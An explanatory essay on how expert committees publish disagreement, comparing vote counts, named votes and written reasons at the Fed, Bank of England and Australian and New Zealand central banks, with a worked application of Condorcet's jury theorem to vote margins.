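# Publishing expert dissent: split votes, minority reports and institutional credibility

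## What does it mean for a committee to publish its disagreement?

Governments hand many hard questions to small groups of experts. A central bank's committee sets an interest rate, a bench of judges rules on an appeal, and a panel of scientists advises a ministry on whether a pollutant is dangerous and at what dose. Members of these groups often disagree, and law or custom determines how much of the disagreement outsiders see. Some groups publish a single text that doesn't mention any disagreement, while others name all the dissenters and print their reasons.

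A dissent, here, is a member's recorded vote or statement against the committee's decision or report. Consensus means that no member formally opposes the text, even if some disagree with it. People sign documents they have doubts about because the doubts are small or because they will need their colleagues' goodwill later. Silent dissent is this kind of disagreement, which the vote doesn't record. A committee presents a united front when it gives one view in public, whatever its members said in private.

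### The steps of disclosure

From least to most disclosure, a committee can publish:

1. One agreed text. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, issues summaries for policymakers only after governments have agreed every sentence (line-by-line approval).
2. An unattributed account of the range of views. The European Central Bank does this in the accounts of its policy meetings, which leave out how individual members voted, according to Central Banking's *Should the ECB disclose governing council members’ votes?*
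3. A vote count without names, or unattributed vote, as at the Reserve Bank of Australia.
4. Named, or attributed, votes. The United States Federal Reserve lists its voters by name in the statement after each meeting, with little more than a line on what a dissenter would have preferred.
5. Named votes with reasons, as at the Reserve Bank of New Zealand since May 2026.
6. A separate minority report, in which the losing side writes out its own view and reasons. Britain's Royal Commission on the Poor Laws produced a famous one in 1909, when Beatrice Webb and three other members published a full-length alternative to the majority's report.

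The order follows how closely an outsider can tie a view to a person. This doesn't quite match how much the outsider learns, since a long account without names can contain far more argument than a 6 to 3 vote count alone.

The Reserve Bank of Australia began publishing vote counts in July 2025. Its *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* from that month records six members in favour of leaving the rate unchanged and three against. An independent review of the bank had recommended publishing the counts but not members' names. The reviewers argued, in a passage reprinted in the Australian trade publication The Adviser, that a count shows how close a decision was, and that a close vote to change rates is informative because it suggests the bank is nearing the end of a run of changes. They thought publishing names "could stifle open and frank discussions" and expose members to lobbying.

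When the trade journal Central Banking surveyed 33 central banks for 2023, 58% did not publish individual votes, down from 79% the year before. Such a steep drop in one year is probably partly due to a change in which banks responded.

New Zealand went from publishing only vote counts to publishing names and reasons within about six months. In November 2025 its monetary policy committee cut the rate by 5 votes to 1 (O'Leary, *RBNZ Lowers OCR 25bp To 2.25%*), but at the time the bank did not name the dissenter. The following April the bank and the finance minister agreed new rules, under which the bank publishes how each member voted. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Enhanced Monetary Policy Committee transparency changes announced* (2026) summarises them. The committee is still supposed to seek consensus where it can, but it intends to attribute material differences of view to individual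 members even when it reaches consensus.

The first meeting under those rules, on 27 May 2026, ended in a tie. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *OCR held at 2.25%* (2026), Governor Anna Breman, Karen Silk and Paul Conway voted to hold the rate at 2.25%, while Carl Hansen, Hayley Gourley and Prasanna Gai voted to raise it to 2.5%. All six accepted the same central projection for the rate and expected to raise it at coming meetings, but they disagreed about whether to start that day. Someone who saw only the 3–3 vote could mistake this for a disagreement about where the economy was heading.

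The names became more useful at a later meeting. On 28 October the committee, by then with seven members, voted 4 to 3 to hold the rate at 2.75%. *Reserve Bank’s surprise OCR hold* (Oliver, 2026) lists how each member voted. Hansen and Gai, who had wanted a rise in May, voted to hold, while Silk and Conway, who had voted to hold in May, wanted a rise. Four of the six people who sat at both meetings had changed sides, though the rate had gone up by half a point in between, so the question was different. The counts alone, 3 to 3 and then 4 to 3, would have hidden these changes, and a reader could reasonably have guessed that the two camps were fixed and a newcomer had tipped the balance.

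### Bodies that decide and bodies that advise

A central bank committee has to set a single interest rate. When New Zealand's committee tied in May, the chair's casting vote kept the rate unchanged. Courts also have to reach one result, and a 5 to 4 judgment binds the loser as firmly as a 9 to 0 one. A dissent in such a body does not change the outcome. Its readers are mostly people with a later decision in mind, such as traders guessing at the next rate, legislators who want to hold members to account, and future judges. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896, Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the United States Supreme Court to vote against racially segregated railway cars. Homer Plessy still lost, but the Court ruled against segregation in public schools in 1954.

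A scientific panel usually reports what it believes and leaves the action to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) similarly distinguishes commissions that only form a shared belief and pass it on as advice from those that set a budget or an ethical standard themselves. An advisory panel doesn't have to agree, because a minister can receive "most of us think the safe limit is here, two of us think it is lower, and these are our reasons" and still make a decision. The dissent is then part of the advice, and the minister is free to side with it. If the panel leaves it out, the minister's decision rests on a more settled view than the panel held.

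That is the main reason for an advisory panel to publish its dissents. The main reason against it is that a minister who would rather do nothing can use any minority report as a respectable excuse, however weak the dissenters' evidence. A central bank faces less of this risk because no one outside it chooses between its majority and minority views.

The two kinds of body also tend to disagree about different things. Whether a panel of climate scientists has correctly forecast the temperature in 2100 depends on facts about the world, while whether a parliament is right to spend more on hospitals also depends on what matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in discussing what could make a group's answer correct. Interest rates look more like the hospital case. In October New Zealand's committee agreed on the outlook for inflation but split over how much weight to give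 the various risks and when to respond to them, according to The Business Times' *New Zealand central bank unexpectedly holds rates, signals likely hikes* (2026). Members can disagree in this way without anyone having misread the evidence.

### Three senses of credibility

Both sides of the disclosure debate appeal to credibility. Announcing New Zealand's new rules, Breman said transparency keeps central banks accountable and "credible in their decisions". Credibility can mean at least three things, and a change in disclosure could easily raise one while lowering another.

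A body may be credible in the sense that outsiders can predict its decisions. New Zealand's committee fell short of that standard on 28 October, when it held rates although 22 of 27 economists in a Reuters poll had forecast a rise. The Australian bank Westpac said that, outside the Covid pandemic, the committee had never before held rates when markets put the chance of a rise above 70%. The committee had published names and reasons since May, and this did not prevent the surprise, though one meeting is weak evidence about a policy.

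Or outsiders may trust the body, meaning that they believe its members are competent and honest. They can predict a body's decisions without trusting it, as they could with a court that always ruled for the government.

The remaining sense is compliance: people do what the body decides or, where it only advises, the government adopts the advice. A litigant who thinks the judges are incompetent still pays the damages because bailiffs can enforce the judgment. An advisory panel has no such power, so compliance depends much more on trust, and a government may shelve even a trusted panel's advice as too expensive. New Zealand's October decision took effect regardless of what anyone thought of it. Stephen Toplis, head of research at the bank BNZ, said he was "frankly flabbergasted", but the one-year swap rate, which feeds into fixed mortgage rates, still fell by 20 basis points (0.2 percentage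 points).

### What an outsider can learn from a vote count

Suppose a committee of nine is choosing between two options, one of which is correct. An outsider beforehand thinks the two equally likely, and each member independently has a 60% chance of picking the correct one. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is based on this model. It shows that if members are independent, equally competent, and more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right grows with the size of the committee and approaches certainty.

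The same model can be run backwards, from the count to the chance that the majority got it right. Each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each vote for the other option divides them by 1.5. Opposing votes therefore cancel, and only the margin is left. Write *p* for each member's chance of being right and *m* for the margin, the majority's votes minus the minority's. Condorcet's formula for the probability that the majority is right is:

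p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m)

A 7 to 2 vote has a margin of 5, so the odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 88%. The probabilities for the other possible votes are below, along with how often each vote would occur in a committee like this one.

| Vote | Margin | How often it occurs | Chance the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 1 | 42% | 60% |
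| 6 to 3 | 3 | 33% | 77% |
| 7 to 2 | 5 | 18% | 88% |
| 8 to 1 | 7 | 6% | 94% |
| 9 to 0 | 9 | 1% | 97% |

If the committee publishes only the outcome, the reader has to average over all five rows, weighting each by how often it occurs, which gives 73%. That figure is too high after a 5 to 4 vote, the most common result, and too low after any other count. After a 5 to 4 vote, the reader should be exactly as confident as if one randomly chosen member had given an opinion, because the other eight votes cancel out.

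In this model, the probability that a majority is right depends on its margin in votes, whatever the size of the committee. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. The Straits Times' *Australian central bank chief signals pause after split decision* (2026) describes the Australian board's 6 to 3 vote to raise its rate on 3 November 2026. If its members fitted the model and each had a 60% chance of being right, the decision would have a 77% chance of being correct, the same as a 3 to 0 vote on a board of three. Nobody knows whether they fit the model or whether 60% is the right figure.

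List also accounts for how likely the winning option seemed before the vote, which Condorcet's formula leaves out. If the outsider had given it only a 30% chance of being right, a 5 to 4 vote in its favour raises that to about 39%, so the outsider should still think the majority is probably wrong. A 7 to 2 vote raises it to about 76%.

These numbers are wrong if the members don't judge independently. Models of dependent voting often include an opinion leader, whose judgment each of the others copies with some probability. If eight members copy the chair, a 9 to 0 vote reflects only one opinion, and the majority is right 60% of the time instead of 97%. Members may copy for several reasons, including a wish to look competent.

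Committee members can make the same mistake without copying one another. Nine people who read the same misleading briefing will tend to go wrong together, and a secret ballot does not help, because the error came from the briefing. Most committees share evidence on purpose, which helps them make decisions but makes it hard to apply Condorcet's formula, which assumes independent votes. However large the committee, its majority can do no better in the long run than the shared evidence allows. When members discuss what they know, each votes with more information, but their votes also grow more alike. Unanimity after a long meeting may therefore come from nine better-informed people and still count for fewer than nine separate opinions.

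Silent dissent also distorts the calculation. If two of the seven members in a 7 to 2 majority privately preferred the other option, the real split was 5 to 4, and a reader who calculates 88% should have calculated 60%.

Outsiders cannot check for any of this from the vote count alone. If the committee publishes names, they can see over a year or two whether the same people always vote with the chair. If it publishes reasons, they can sometimes tell whether seven votes came from seven lines of argument or from one staff forecast.

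## How often do Federal Reserve policymakers dissent, and what do the votes leave out?

The Federal Reserve publishes its rate-setters' votes on the day of the decision and transcripts of their discussions about five years later. Economists have compared the two to see how often members object to a decision and then vote for it.

### Who votes, and how a dissent is recorded

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has twelve votes. Seven belong to the governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms, and one belongs to the president of the New York Reserve Bank. The presidents of the other eleven regional Reserve Banks take turns holding the remaining four votes for a year at a time. When every post is filled, nineteen governors and bank presidents attend, argue and submit forecasts, whether or not they have a vote that year. The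 regional presidents are further from electoral politics than the governors. Each bank's directors appoint its president, subject to the governors' approval, and commercial banks elect six of the nine directors, according to *Documenting FOMC Voting Patterns* (2006).

The committee meets eight times a year. Its statements give each dissenter only a clause, and some dissenters later publish fuller reasons. Two days after voting for a rate rise in July, Neel Kashkari (2026) explained in *Statement on My FOMC Dissent* that inflation had been above the 2% target for more than five years. The minutes, published three weeks after the meeting, contain much more argument but don't name the policymakers who made it. Readers have to infer how many policymakers held a view from words such as "some" and "most", which Meade, Burk and Josselyn (2015) studied in *The FOMC meeting minutes*.

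### The record since 1936

Thornton and Wheelock (2014), in *Making sense of dissents*, compiled dissents on the Federal Open Market Committee from 1936, when it took its modern form, to 2013. Members rarely dissented in the first twenty years. Madeira, Madeira and Santos Monteiro (2019) explain in *The origins of monetary policy disagreement* that members had little to object to, because the full committee had only four scheduled meetings a year and its instructions were vague. In the mid-1950s the committee began to meet every few weeks, with all members voting on the instructions to the official who trades bonds for the Fed. Dissents became more common from 1957 and rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

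The St. Louis Fed's *A Timeline of “No” Votes* extends the count to the end of 2016.

| Chair | In office | Dissents | Dissents per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriner Eccles | 1934–48 | 13 | 0.23 |
| Thomas McCabe | 1948–51 | 0 | 0.00 |
| William McChesney Martin | 1951–70 | 137 | 0.51 |
| Arthur Burns | 1970–78 | 63 | 0.62 |
| G. William Miller | 1978–79 | 27 | 1.42 |
| Paul Volcker | 1979–87 | 92 | 1.23 |
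| Alan Greenspan | 1987–2006 | 82 | 0.54 |
| Ben Bernanke | 2006–14 | 48 | 0.73 |
| Janet Yellen (to end of 2016) | from 2014 | 18 | 0.78 |

Madeira and colleagues calculate that dissents made up 6.4% of all votes between 1957 and early 2018. With twelve voters, that was enough to produce at least one dissent in more than half of the quarters under every chair in the period. The dissents were spread across many members. Of the 147 people who served, 81 dissented at least once, and only four did so in half their votes or more.

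Regional presidents cast 54% of the dissents whose direction the St. Louis Fed could classify, and governors cast the rest. Presidents wanted tighter policy (usually higher interest rates) in 190 of their 227 dissents, while governors wanted easier policy in 125 of their 194. Another 59 dissents fit neither category, because the records give no reason or because the member objected to wording about future policy.

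Some researchers explain the difference by saying that governors owe their jobs to politicians, who want low unemployment before the next election. Madeira and colleagues list studies that attribute it to the two groups' careers, and one from 1991 that found no significant difference in how they voted. Governors also almost stopped dissenting for about thirty years, which is hard to explain by their ties to politicians because those ties did not change. Governors dissented 63 times in the 1980s, according to Lacker (2024), in *Governance and Diversity*. After December 1994, the only governors to dissent before 2025 were Mark Olson in 2005 and Michelle Bowman in 2024, according to the list in Gioino (2026), *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. Nathan Sheets, a former senior Fed economist, told the Star Tribune that the momentum for governors to support the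 chair was "enormous".

Thornton and Wheelock found that around 1980 there were more dissents when inflation or unemployment was high. At other times, the number of dissents was not correlated with either.

Madeira and colleagues think this is because the level of inflation matters less than its cause. In their model, each member's preferred interest rate depends on how far inflation is above target and how far output is above its normal level (the output gap). Members differ in the weight they give to each. A member dissents if the preferred rate is further from the chair's than some threshold, which stands for how much the committee values consensus. In their worked example a "hawk", who cares more about inflation than the chair does and less about output, disagrees with the chair by an amount proportional to:

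|0.5 × (inflation − target) − 0.25 × output gap|

If strong consumer demand pushes inflation one point above target and output two points above normal, the two terms cancel and the hawk agrees with the chair. If an oil shock raises inflation by the same one point but pushes output two points below normal, the terms add up to 1 and the hawk may dissent. In regressions on votes from 1957 to 2018, inflation caused by supply shocks such as higher oil prices raised dissent, and inflation caused by demand lowered it. The shocks were inferred from an estimated model of the whole economy, so the result depends on the accuracy of that model.

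Tsang and Yang (2023), in *Agree to Disagree*, suggest that formal dissent is a poor measure of disagreement. They trained a neural network on votes and transcripts from 1976 to 2017 to score how much each member disagreed at each meeting. Members often had reservations about decisions they voted for, and these reservations mostly reflected current or forecast economic data.

### Objecting aloud and voting yes

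Ellen Meade compared what Federal Reserve policymakers said in meetings from 1989 to 1997 with how they voted. At each meeting, Alan Greenspan, then chair, proposed an interest rate and a "bias", a hint about the direction of the next move, and members responded before voting on the two together. Her original 2005 article overstated the disagreement. According to the corrected figures in Meade (2017), *Revision to "The FOMC"*, 11.8% of voters spoke against the proposed rate and 19.1% against the proposed bias, but only 7.5% of votes were dissents. Even if every dissenter had objected to the bias, more than half of those who spoke against it must have voted for the combined proposal.

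Some members who disagreed with the chair in discussion but voted with him may have changed their minds. Meade thinks it more likely that they voiced small differences with the chair but voted against him only over large ones. They may have feared that many dissents would weaken the Fed, or felt that they owed support to the chair, who had to defend the decision before Congress. Meade cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 9% in published decisions and 40% in the justices' private conference votes.

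Participants without a vote spoke against the proposed rate more often than voters did, 19.3% compared with 11.8%. Every governor has a vote and every non-voter is a regional president, so the gap could reflect different views between governors and presidents rather than a tendency for people to be more cautious when they have a vote. Voters and non-voters objected to the proposed bias about equally often.

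The pattern began before Greenspan became chair. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) read Fed meeting transcripts from 1966 to 1990 and coded by hand which policy each participant wanted and why. Participants often arrived wanting two or three different decisions, despite having the same staff forecasts. They differed mainly in their beliefs about how much a rate rise would reduce inflation and how many jobs would be lost. The final decision followed the chair's preference almost one for one.

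In *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), an essay on the study, Howes and colleagues also report that after a member dissented, later decisions moved less towards what that member wanted, even when they controlled for the substance of the member's arguments. If members knew this, they had a good reason not to dissent. The finding does not show that colleagues were punishing dissenters, who may already have been drifting away from the rest of the committee. One committee member, in remarks from the late 2000s collected in Wrightson's *Value of Dissents*, remembered colleagues patting a frequent dissenter on the back at lunch and telling him "Good try, pal".

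### Was there a limit under Greenspan?

Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described an unwritten limit on dissent in his memoir *A Term at the Fed* (2004). He pictured two red chairs at the table for dissenters. Once both were taken, nobody else could dissent, because a third "no" would look like a revolt against the Fed chair.

The votes are roughly consistent with this. Four members dissented in October 1992, before Meyer arrived, but they were two pairs on opposite sides. No meeting had four dissents again until April 2026. This is weak evidence for a limit, though, because dissents were so few that a third at the same meeting would have been rare anyway. Greenspan faced 0.54 dissents per meeting. If twelve voters had dissented independently at that average rate, three or more would have done so together about once in 68 meetings, or roughly twice in his eighteen years as chair,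 so the effect of a limit would barely show in the counts. But the rate may have been so low partly because members knew about the limit. The evidence for a limit is mostly Meyer's account, with some support from Meade's finding that members who objected usually voted yes.

### The silent dissents of December 2025

Outsiders can look for disagreement in the forecasts instead of waiting for the transcripts. Four times a year, each participant anonymously submits the interest rate they consider appropriate for the end of the year, and the Fed publishes the answers as dots on a chart. The December meeting is the last of the year, so each participant's dot for that year is nearly a vote on the decision the committee has just made.

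On 10 December 2025 the committee cut its rate by a quarter point. Jeff Schmid of the Kansas City Fed and Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed dissented because they wanted no cut. But six participants had projected a year-end rate that implied no cut, according to MNI's *Fed Minutes Preview* (2025). Advisor Perspectives' *The Fed's Silent Dissenters* (2025) calls the other four "silent dissenters". The objectors included regional presidents without a vote that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025). Because the projections are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the four voted for a cut they opposed.

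### From unanimity to 8 to 4

Jerome Powell, who became chair in 2018, did not face a dissent until his eleventh meeting, in June 2019. From July 2022 to July 2024, during most of the Fed's fight against post-pandemic inflation, nobody dissented. Stoll (2025), in *Groupthink Sets in at Powell’s Federal Reserve*, took this as a sign that the committee had run out of ideas. The older transcripts give reason to doubt this, since they record plenty of argument at meetings that ended in near-unanimous votes.

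In March 2025 Governor Christopher Waller dissented over how fast the Fed was shrinking its bond holdings. Dissents over interest rates followed in July.

| Meeting | Decision | Vote | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hold | 9–2 | Waller, Bowman: cut |
| September 2025 | Cut ¼ point | 11–1 | Miran: larger cut |
| October 2025 | Cut ¼ point | 10–2 | Miran: larger cut; Schmid: no cut |
| December 2025 | Cut ¼ point | 9–3 | Miran: larger cut; Schmid, Goolsbee: no cut |
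| January 2026 | Hold | 10–2 | Miran, Waller: cut |
| March 2026 | Hold | 11–1 | Miran: cut |
| April 2026 | Hold | 8–4 | Miran: cut; Hammack, Kashkari, Logan: wording |
| June 2026 | Hold | 12–0 | None |
| July 2026 | Hold | 9–3 | Hammack, Kashkari, Logan: rise |

The vote of 29 April, almost certainly Powell's last as chair, had four dissents, the most since October 1992, but the count is misleading because the dissenters wanted different things. The Federal Reserve (2026) statement lists Governor Stephen Miran as wanting a cut, while Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed, Kashkari, and Lorie Logan of the Dallas Fed supported holding the rate but objected to an "easing bias" in the text. Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026) explains that the phrase at issue, "additional adjustments", implied that the cuts of late 2025 would continue. In *Statement from Federal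 Reserve Bank of Cleveland President Beth Hammack* (2026), Hammack wrote that the phrase signalled a pause in the cuts rather than an end to them, and that the outlook no longer justified this. Powell replied that the committee did not need to rush to change the wording when events could look different within 30 or 60 days.

On the rate alone, the committee split 11 to 1, a margin of 10. Condorcet's formula depends only on the margin, so someone applying it to the recorded 8 to 4 vote would have used 4 instead. Three of the four dissenters also leaned the opposite way from the fourth. Wording disputes like this account for some of the 59 dissents that the St. Louis Fed could not classify.

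### Dissent under Warsh

Kevin Warsh took over as chair in time for the June meeting, which ended in a 12 to 0 vote. The June statement, reprinted in Derivative Path's *FOMC Side by Side Comparison July 2026* (2026), opened with the vote count, as did the July statement. The July statement was short, with no hint about the next move and no list of the members who voted with the majority. Members have less to object to in a shorter statement. Thornton and Wheelock had noticed that the number of dissents seemed to depend partly on the committee's language.

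In July, Hammack, Kashkari and Logan voted against the rate itself because they wanted to raise it. No chair since the 1970s had met so much opposition so early, according to Reuters' *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026). Warsh said he was "heartened". He had repeatedly promised "a good family fight", and he has argued that "messier" meetings, where members openly debate their differences, lead to better decisions, as Financial Express' *US Fed keeps rates unchanged, but with 3 dissents* (2026) reports. In late 2025, Waller was also relaxed about dissent, except when votes split 7 to 5. In remarks quoted in William Blair's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026*, he worried that one person switching sides could then reverse the course of policy.

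The committee raised its rate in September for the first time in three years, to between 3.75% and 4%. On 28 October it held the rate there by 10 votes to 2. Hammack wanted another rise, and so did Governor Lisa Cook, who had never dissented before. Gioino reports that a governor and a regional president had not dissented on the same side since October 1992. Kashkari and Logan, who had dissented in July, voted with the majority.

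The minutes, released on 18 November, show that the split was wider than 10 to 2. Cohen reports in *Savers and borrowers face more Fed rate hikes, minutes show* that "some participants" had favoured a rise at the meeting, while "most" supported the hold. Reasons for waiting included seeing how the September rise worked through the economy and whether investment in AI would last. Almost all participants expected further rises. As in December 2025, readers can't tell whether the extra objectors were non-voters or voters who went along with the hold.

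Waller voted to hold in October, but by the day the minutes came out he was asking for a half-point rise at the next meeting, on 8 and 9 December. He also complained that, without more communication from the Fed, investors would not know whether one rise meant another was coming, according to WFTV's *Fed minutes* (2026).

### How much of this is politics?

President Donald Trump wants lower interest rates and has tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that she could keep her post while the case continues. Jerome Powell said in April that he would stay on as a governor for a time after his term as chair, citing legal attacks on the Fed. In January, MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026) predicted that dissent would become more common, with the increase depending partly on how politicised the Fed became.

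The votes partly fit a political explanation. Between July 2025 and April 2026, three governors nominated by Trump, Miran, Waller and Bowman, dissented on the rate, always in favor of lower rates. Miran did so at every meeting he attended in that period. But from 1936 to 2016, governors also dissented mostly for easier policy, and regional presidents mostly for tighter policy, so the direction of the recent dissents can be explained without Trump. Waller's change of mind also counts against the idea that he was voting to please the White House, at least by late 2026.

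At the same time, Powell's term was running out, and Howes and colleagues suggest that members may feel freer to dissent when a chair is about to leave. Tariffs and the war with Iran also raised prices, and Madeira and colleagues associate this kind of inflation with dissent. Their model only partly matches what happened, because in it a supply shock divides the committee by also lowering output, and in July 2026 the Fed described growth as solid and unemployment as little changed.

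Cook's dissent could be read as defiance of a president who tried to remove her, or just as easily as a response to consumer prices, which had risen 3.7% in the year to September. Dissenters give economic reasons for their votes, and someone with a political motive would do the same. The transcripts of the 2026 meetings are due in early 2032, and the speakers know that outsiders will read them.

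## What changed at the Bank of England as votes and reasons were published by name?

Unlike the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England now publishes every voter's reasons along with the decision. It adopted this practice in stages over 28 years. Its committee has also split more evenly than the Fed's since August 2025, so it is a good case for comparing what readers learn from vote counts, names and reasons.

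### Nine members, each answerable for a vote

The Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, which influences most other British interest rates. Five of its nine members are senior Bank officials: the Governor, three deputy governors and the chief economist. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank, according to CME Group. These external members are mostly economists from universities or finance, and serve three-year terms that the Chancellor can renew once. A Treasury official attends but has no vote.

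Members of the Monetary Policy Committee answer individually for their votes. MPs on the Treasury Committee ask them why they voted as they did, and a member who was outvoted doesn't have to defend the majority's decision. MPs could hardly do this without knowing how each member voted, which the Bank of England Act 1998 requires the minutes to record.

### From names to reasons

For its first eighteen years, the committee published its minutes after announcing its decision, for most of that time about two weeks later. The minutes named the members on each side of the vote but did not attribute arguments to individual members.

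In 2014 the Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor who now chairs the Fed, to review these arrangements. His report, *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, proposed that the Bank transcribe only the final meeting, where members explain and cast their votes, and publish the transcript eight years later. He wanted no transcript of the earlier discussions, to protect the part of the process where members change their minds. He also recommended publishing the minutes with the decision, which the Bank has done since August 2015.

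The Bank still published members' reasons by group. In the August 2025 minutes, one paragraph gave the reasons of all four members who wanted to hold the rate. Readers could match the argument for a half-point cut to Alan Taylor, an external member, only because no other member wanted one.

In November 2025 the Bank set out individual members' views for the first time, Reuters reported. Each member now writes a first-person paragraph of 100 to 200 words, and the paragraphs appear in alphabetical order under the option each member voted for.

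### The voting record since August 2025

| Meeting | Decision | Vote | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Cut to 4% | 5–4 | Greene, Lombardelli, Mann, Pill: hold |
| September 2025 | Hold | 7–2 | Dhingra, Taylor: cut |
| November 2025 | Hold | 5–4 | Breeden, Dhingra, Ramsden, Taylor: cut |
| December 2025 | Cut to 3.75% | 5–4 | Greene, Lombardelli, Mann, Pill: hold |
| February 2026 | Hold | 5–4 | Breeden, Dhingra, Ramsden, Taylor: cut |
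| March 2026 | Hold | 9–0 | None |
| April 2026 | Hold | 8–1 | Pill: rise |
| June 2026 | Hold | 7–2 | Greene, Pill: rise |
| July 2026 | Hold | 6–3 | Greene, Mann, Pill: rise |
| September 2026 | Hold | 6–3 | Greene, Mann, Pill: rise |
| November 2026 | Rise to 4% | 8–1 | Mann: larger rise |

Ten of the eleven meetings had at least one dissent. Dissents made up 28 of the 99 votes, or 28%, compared with 6.4% at the Fed between 1957 and early 2018. The British figure probably overstates the usual rate, because it covers barely more than a year and four of the meetings were decided 5–4.

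The Governor can be outvoted. This first happened to Mervyn King, Governor from 2003 to 2013, in August 2005, when the committee voted 5 to 4 to cut interest rates and he wanted to hold them. He was outvoted again in June 2007, when he wanted a rise, and several times later over how many bonds the Bank should buy. Andrew Bailey, the current Governor, is the only member who was on the winning side at all eleven meetings in the table. This is weak evidence of his powers of persuasion, because in each of the 5 to 4 votes the other eight members were evenly divided, so whichever side he chose would win.

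### Insiders, outsiders and newcomers

In the 2005 vote, all four external members and the chief economist outvoted the Governor and three other Bank officials. Gerlach-Kristen (2009), in *Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC*, found that external members dissented more often than internal ones, usually in favour of lower rates, and suggested that the external members were more averse to recessions.

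Members could vote differently because they have different goals or because they read the economy differently. *Preferences or Private Assessments on a Monetary Policy Committee?* (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2014) tries to separate the two. In its model, each member privately assesses the economy, with some degree of accuracy, and votes for the higher rate if the evidence for it passes a personal threshold, which is low for hawks. The paper estimates both accuracy and thresholds from the votes. Members' private assessments had a strong effect on their votes even after allowing for their thresholds. Internal members assessed the economy more accurately and were more hawkish, though the gap in hawkishness nearly disappeared if the model assumed that members voted strategically. Adding members improved decisions because it pooled more assessments, but most of the gain came from the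 first five.

In *First Impressions Matter* (2016), Hansen and McMahon studied votes from 1997 to 2009 and found that members voted for lower rates as they gained experience. They rejected the explanation that members were learning about the economy or growing more confident in their own judgment. The votes fitted better with newcomers choosing higher rates to show that they were tough on inflation. If that is right, a reader who takes a newcomer's named vote purely as a judgment of the economy will misread it.

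The recent votes don't follow either pattern closely. External members still dissented more often, in 16 of their 44 votes (36%) compared with 12 of 55 (22%) for internal members, but ten of the 16 external dissents were for higher rates. The most frequent dissenter was an internal member, the chief economist Huw Pill, with six dissents. Clare Lombardelli, the deputy governor for monetary policy, backed a cut at her first meeting in August 2024, according to MNI, and opposed one a year later, the reverse of what Hansen and McMahon found. This is only one case, though, and inflation had risen between the two votes.

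In the 5 to 4 votes, the groups of four on either side of Bailey each had two internal and two external members. Deputy governors Sarah Breeden and Dave Ramsden sided with external members Swati Dhingra and Taylor, while Lombardelli and Pill sided with external members Megan Greene and Catherine Mann. Knowing only who had appointed each member would not have been enough to predict the split.

### August 2025: a second ballot

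The first of those votes, in August, needed two ballots because no option won a majority in the first. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2025) records that Bailey asked members to vote on a quarter-point cut, from 4.25% to 4%. He, Breeden, Dhingra and Ramsden voted for it. Greene, Lombardelli, Mann and Pill preferred to hold, and Taylor preferred a half-point cut to 3.75%.

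Bailey then asked the committee to choose between the quarter-point cut and no change. Taylor voted for the cut, which passed 5 to 4. Robinson, in *BOE WATCH*, called the second vote unprecedented and noted that no analyst had publicly forecast so narrow a margin. According to MNI (2025), a financial news service, Bailey could have used his position as Governor to settle the first vote, but he preferred a second vote that was clearly going to pass.

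The procedure favoured the option in the middle. If members always prefer the rate closest to their first choice, a quarter-point cut beats no change by 5 to 4 and a half-point cut by 8 to 1, so the order of the ballots would not have mattered. The result could have been different only if Taylor had refused to compromise.

The Bank's one-page summary gave only the 5 to 4 vote, and readers had to open the minutes to find the first ballot. That ballot showed that five members wanted a cut but disagreed about its size. If Taylor had backed the smaller cut straight away, the final count would have been the same, and his objection would have been a silent dissent.

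### Bailey in the middle

At the next meeting, in September, Breeden, Ramsden and Bailey all voted to hold. In November Breeden and Ramsden voted for a cut again, and no other member changed sides, as MTA, an engineering trade body, pointed out. The committee therefore voted 5 to 4 to hold at 4%.

The first paragraphs published under members' names, in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), showed that the five who voted to hold disagreed about the outlook. Greene, Lombardelli, Mann and Pill were mainly worried that inflation would persist. Bailey's view was closer to that of the four who voted to cut. He found the arguments for higher inflation "less convincing" than those for lower inflation, but wanted more than one month of encouraging data before cutting.

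Readers could tell from the named votes alone, without the paragraphs, that Bailey was the swing voter. Of the five members who voted to hold in November, only he had voted for the August cut. MNI had titled its preview of the meeting "It's All About Bailey" before any of the paragraphs appeared. After the vote, Commons called him the "key swing voter" in *BOE WATCH*.

Davis (2025), in *BoE Review*, had thought that Breeden or Ramsden might vote with Bailey to hold, but in their paragraphs both argued for a cut more strongly than he had expected. He concluded that, barring large surprises, eight members would vote the same way in December, and that Bailey would probably back a cut if the data came in as the Bank forecast. Davis did not rely on Bailey's paragraph alone, because Bailey had also told reporters at the press conference that the data due before December would be very important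 to him.

Davis was right about all nine members. Inflation fell to 3.2%, Bailey switched to voting for a cut, and the committee cut the rate to 3.75% by 5 to 4. In February he switched back, and the committee voted 5 to 4 to hold. No other member switched sides across the four 5 to 4 votes.

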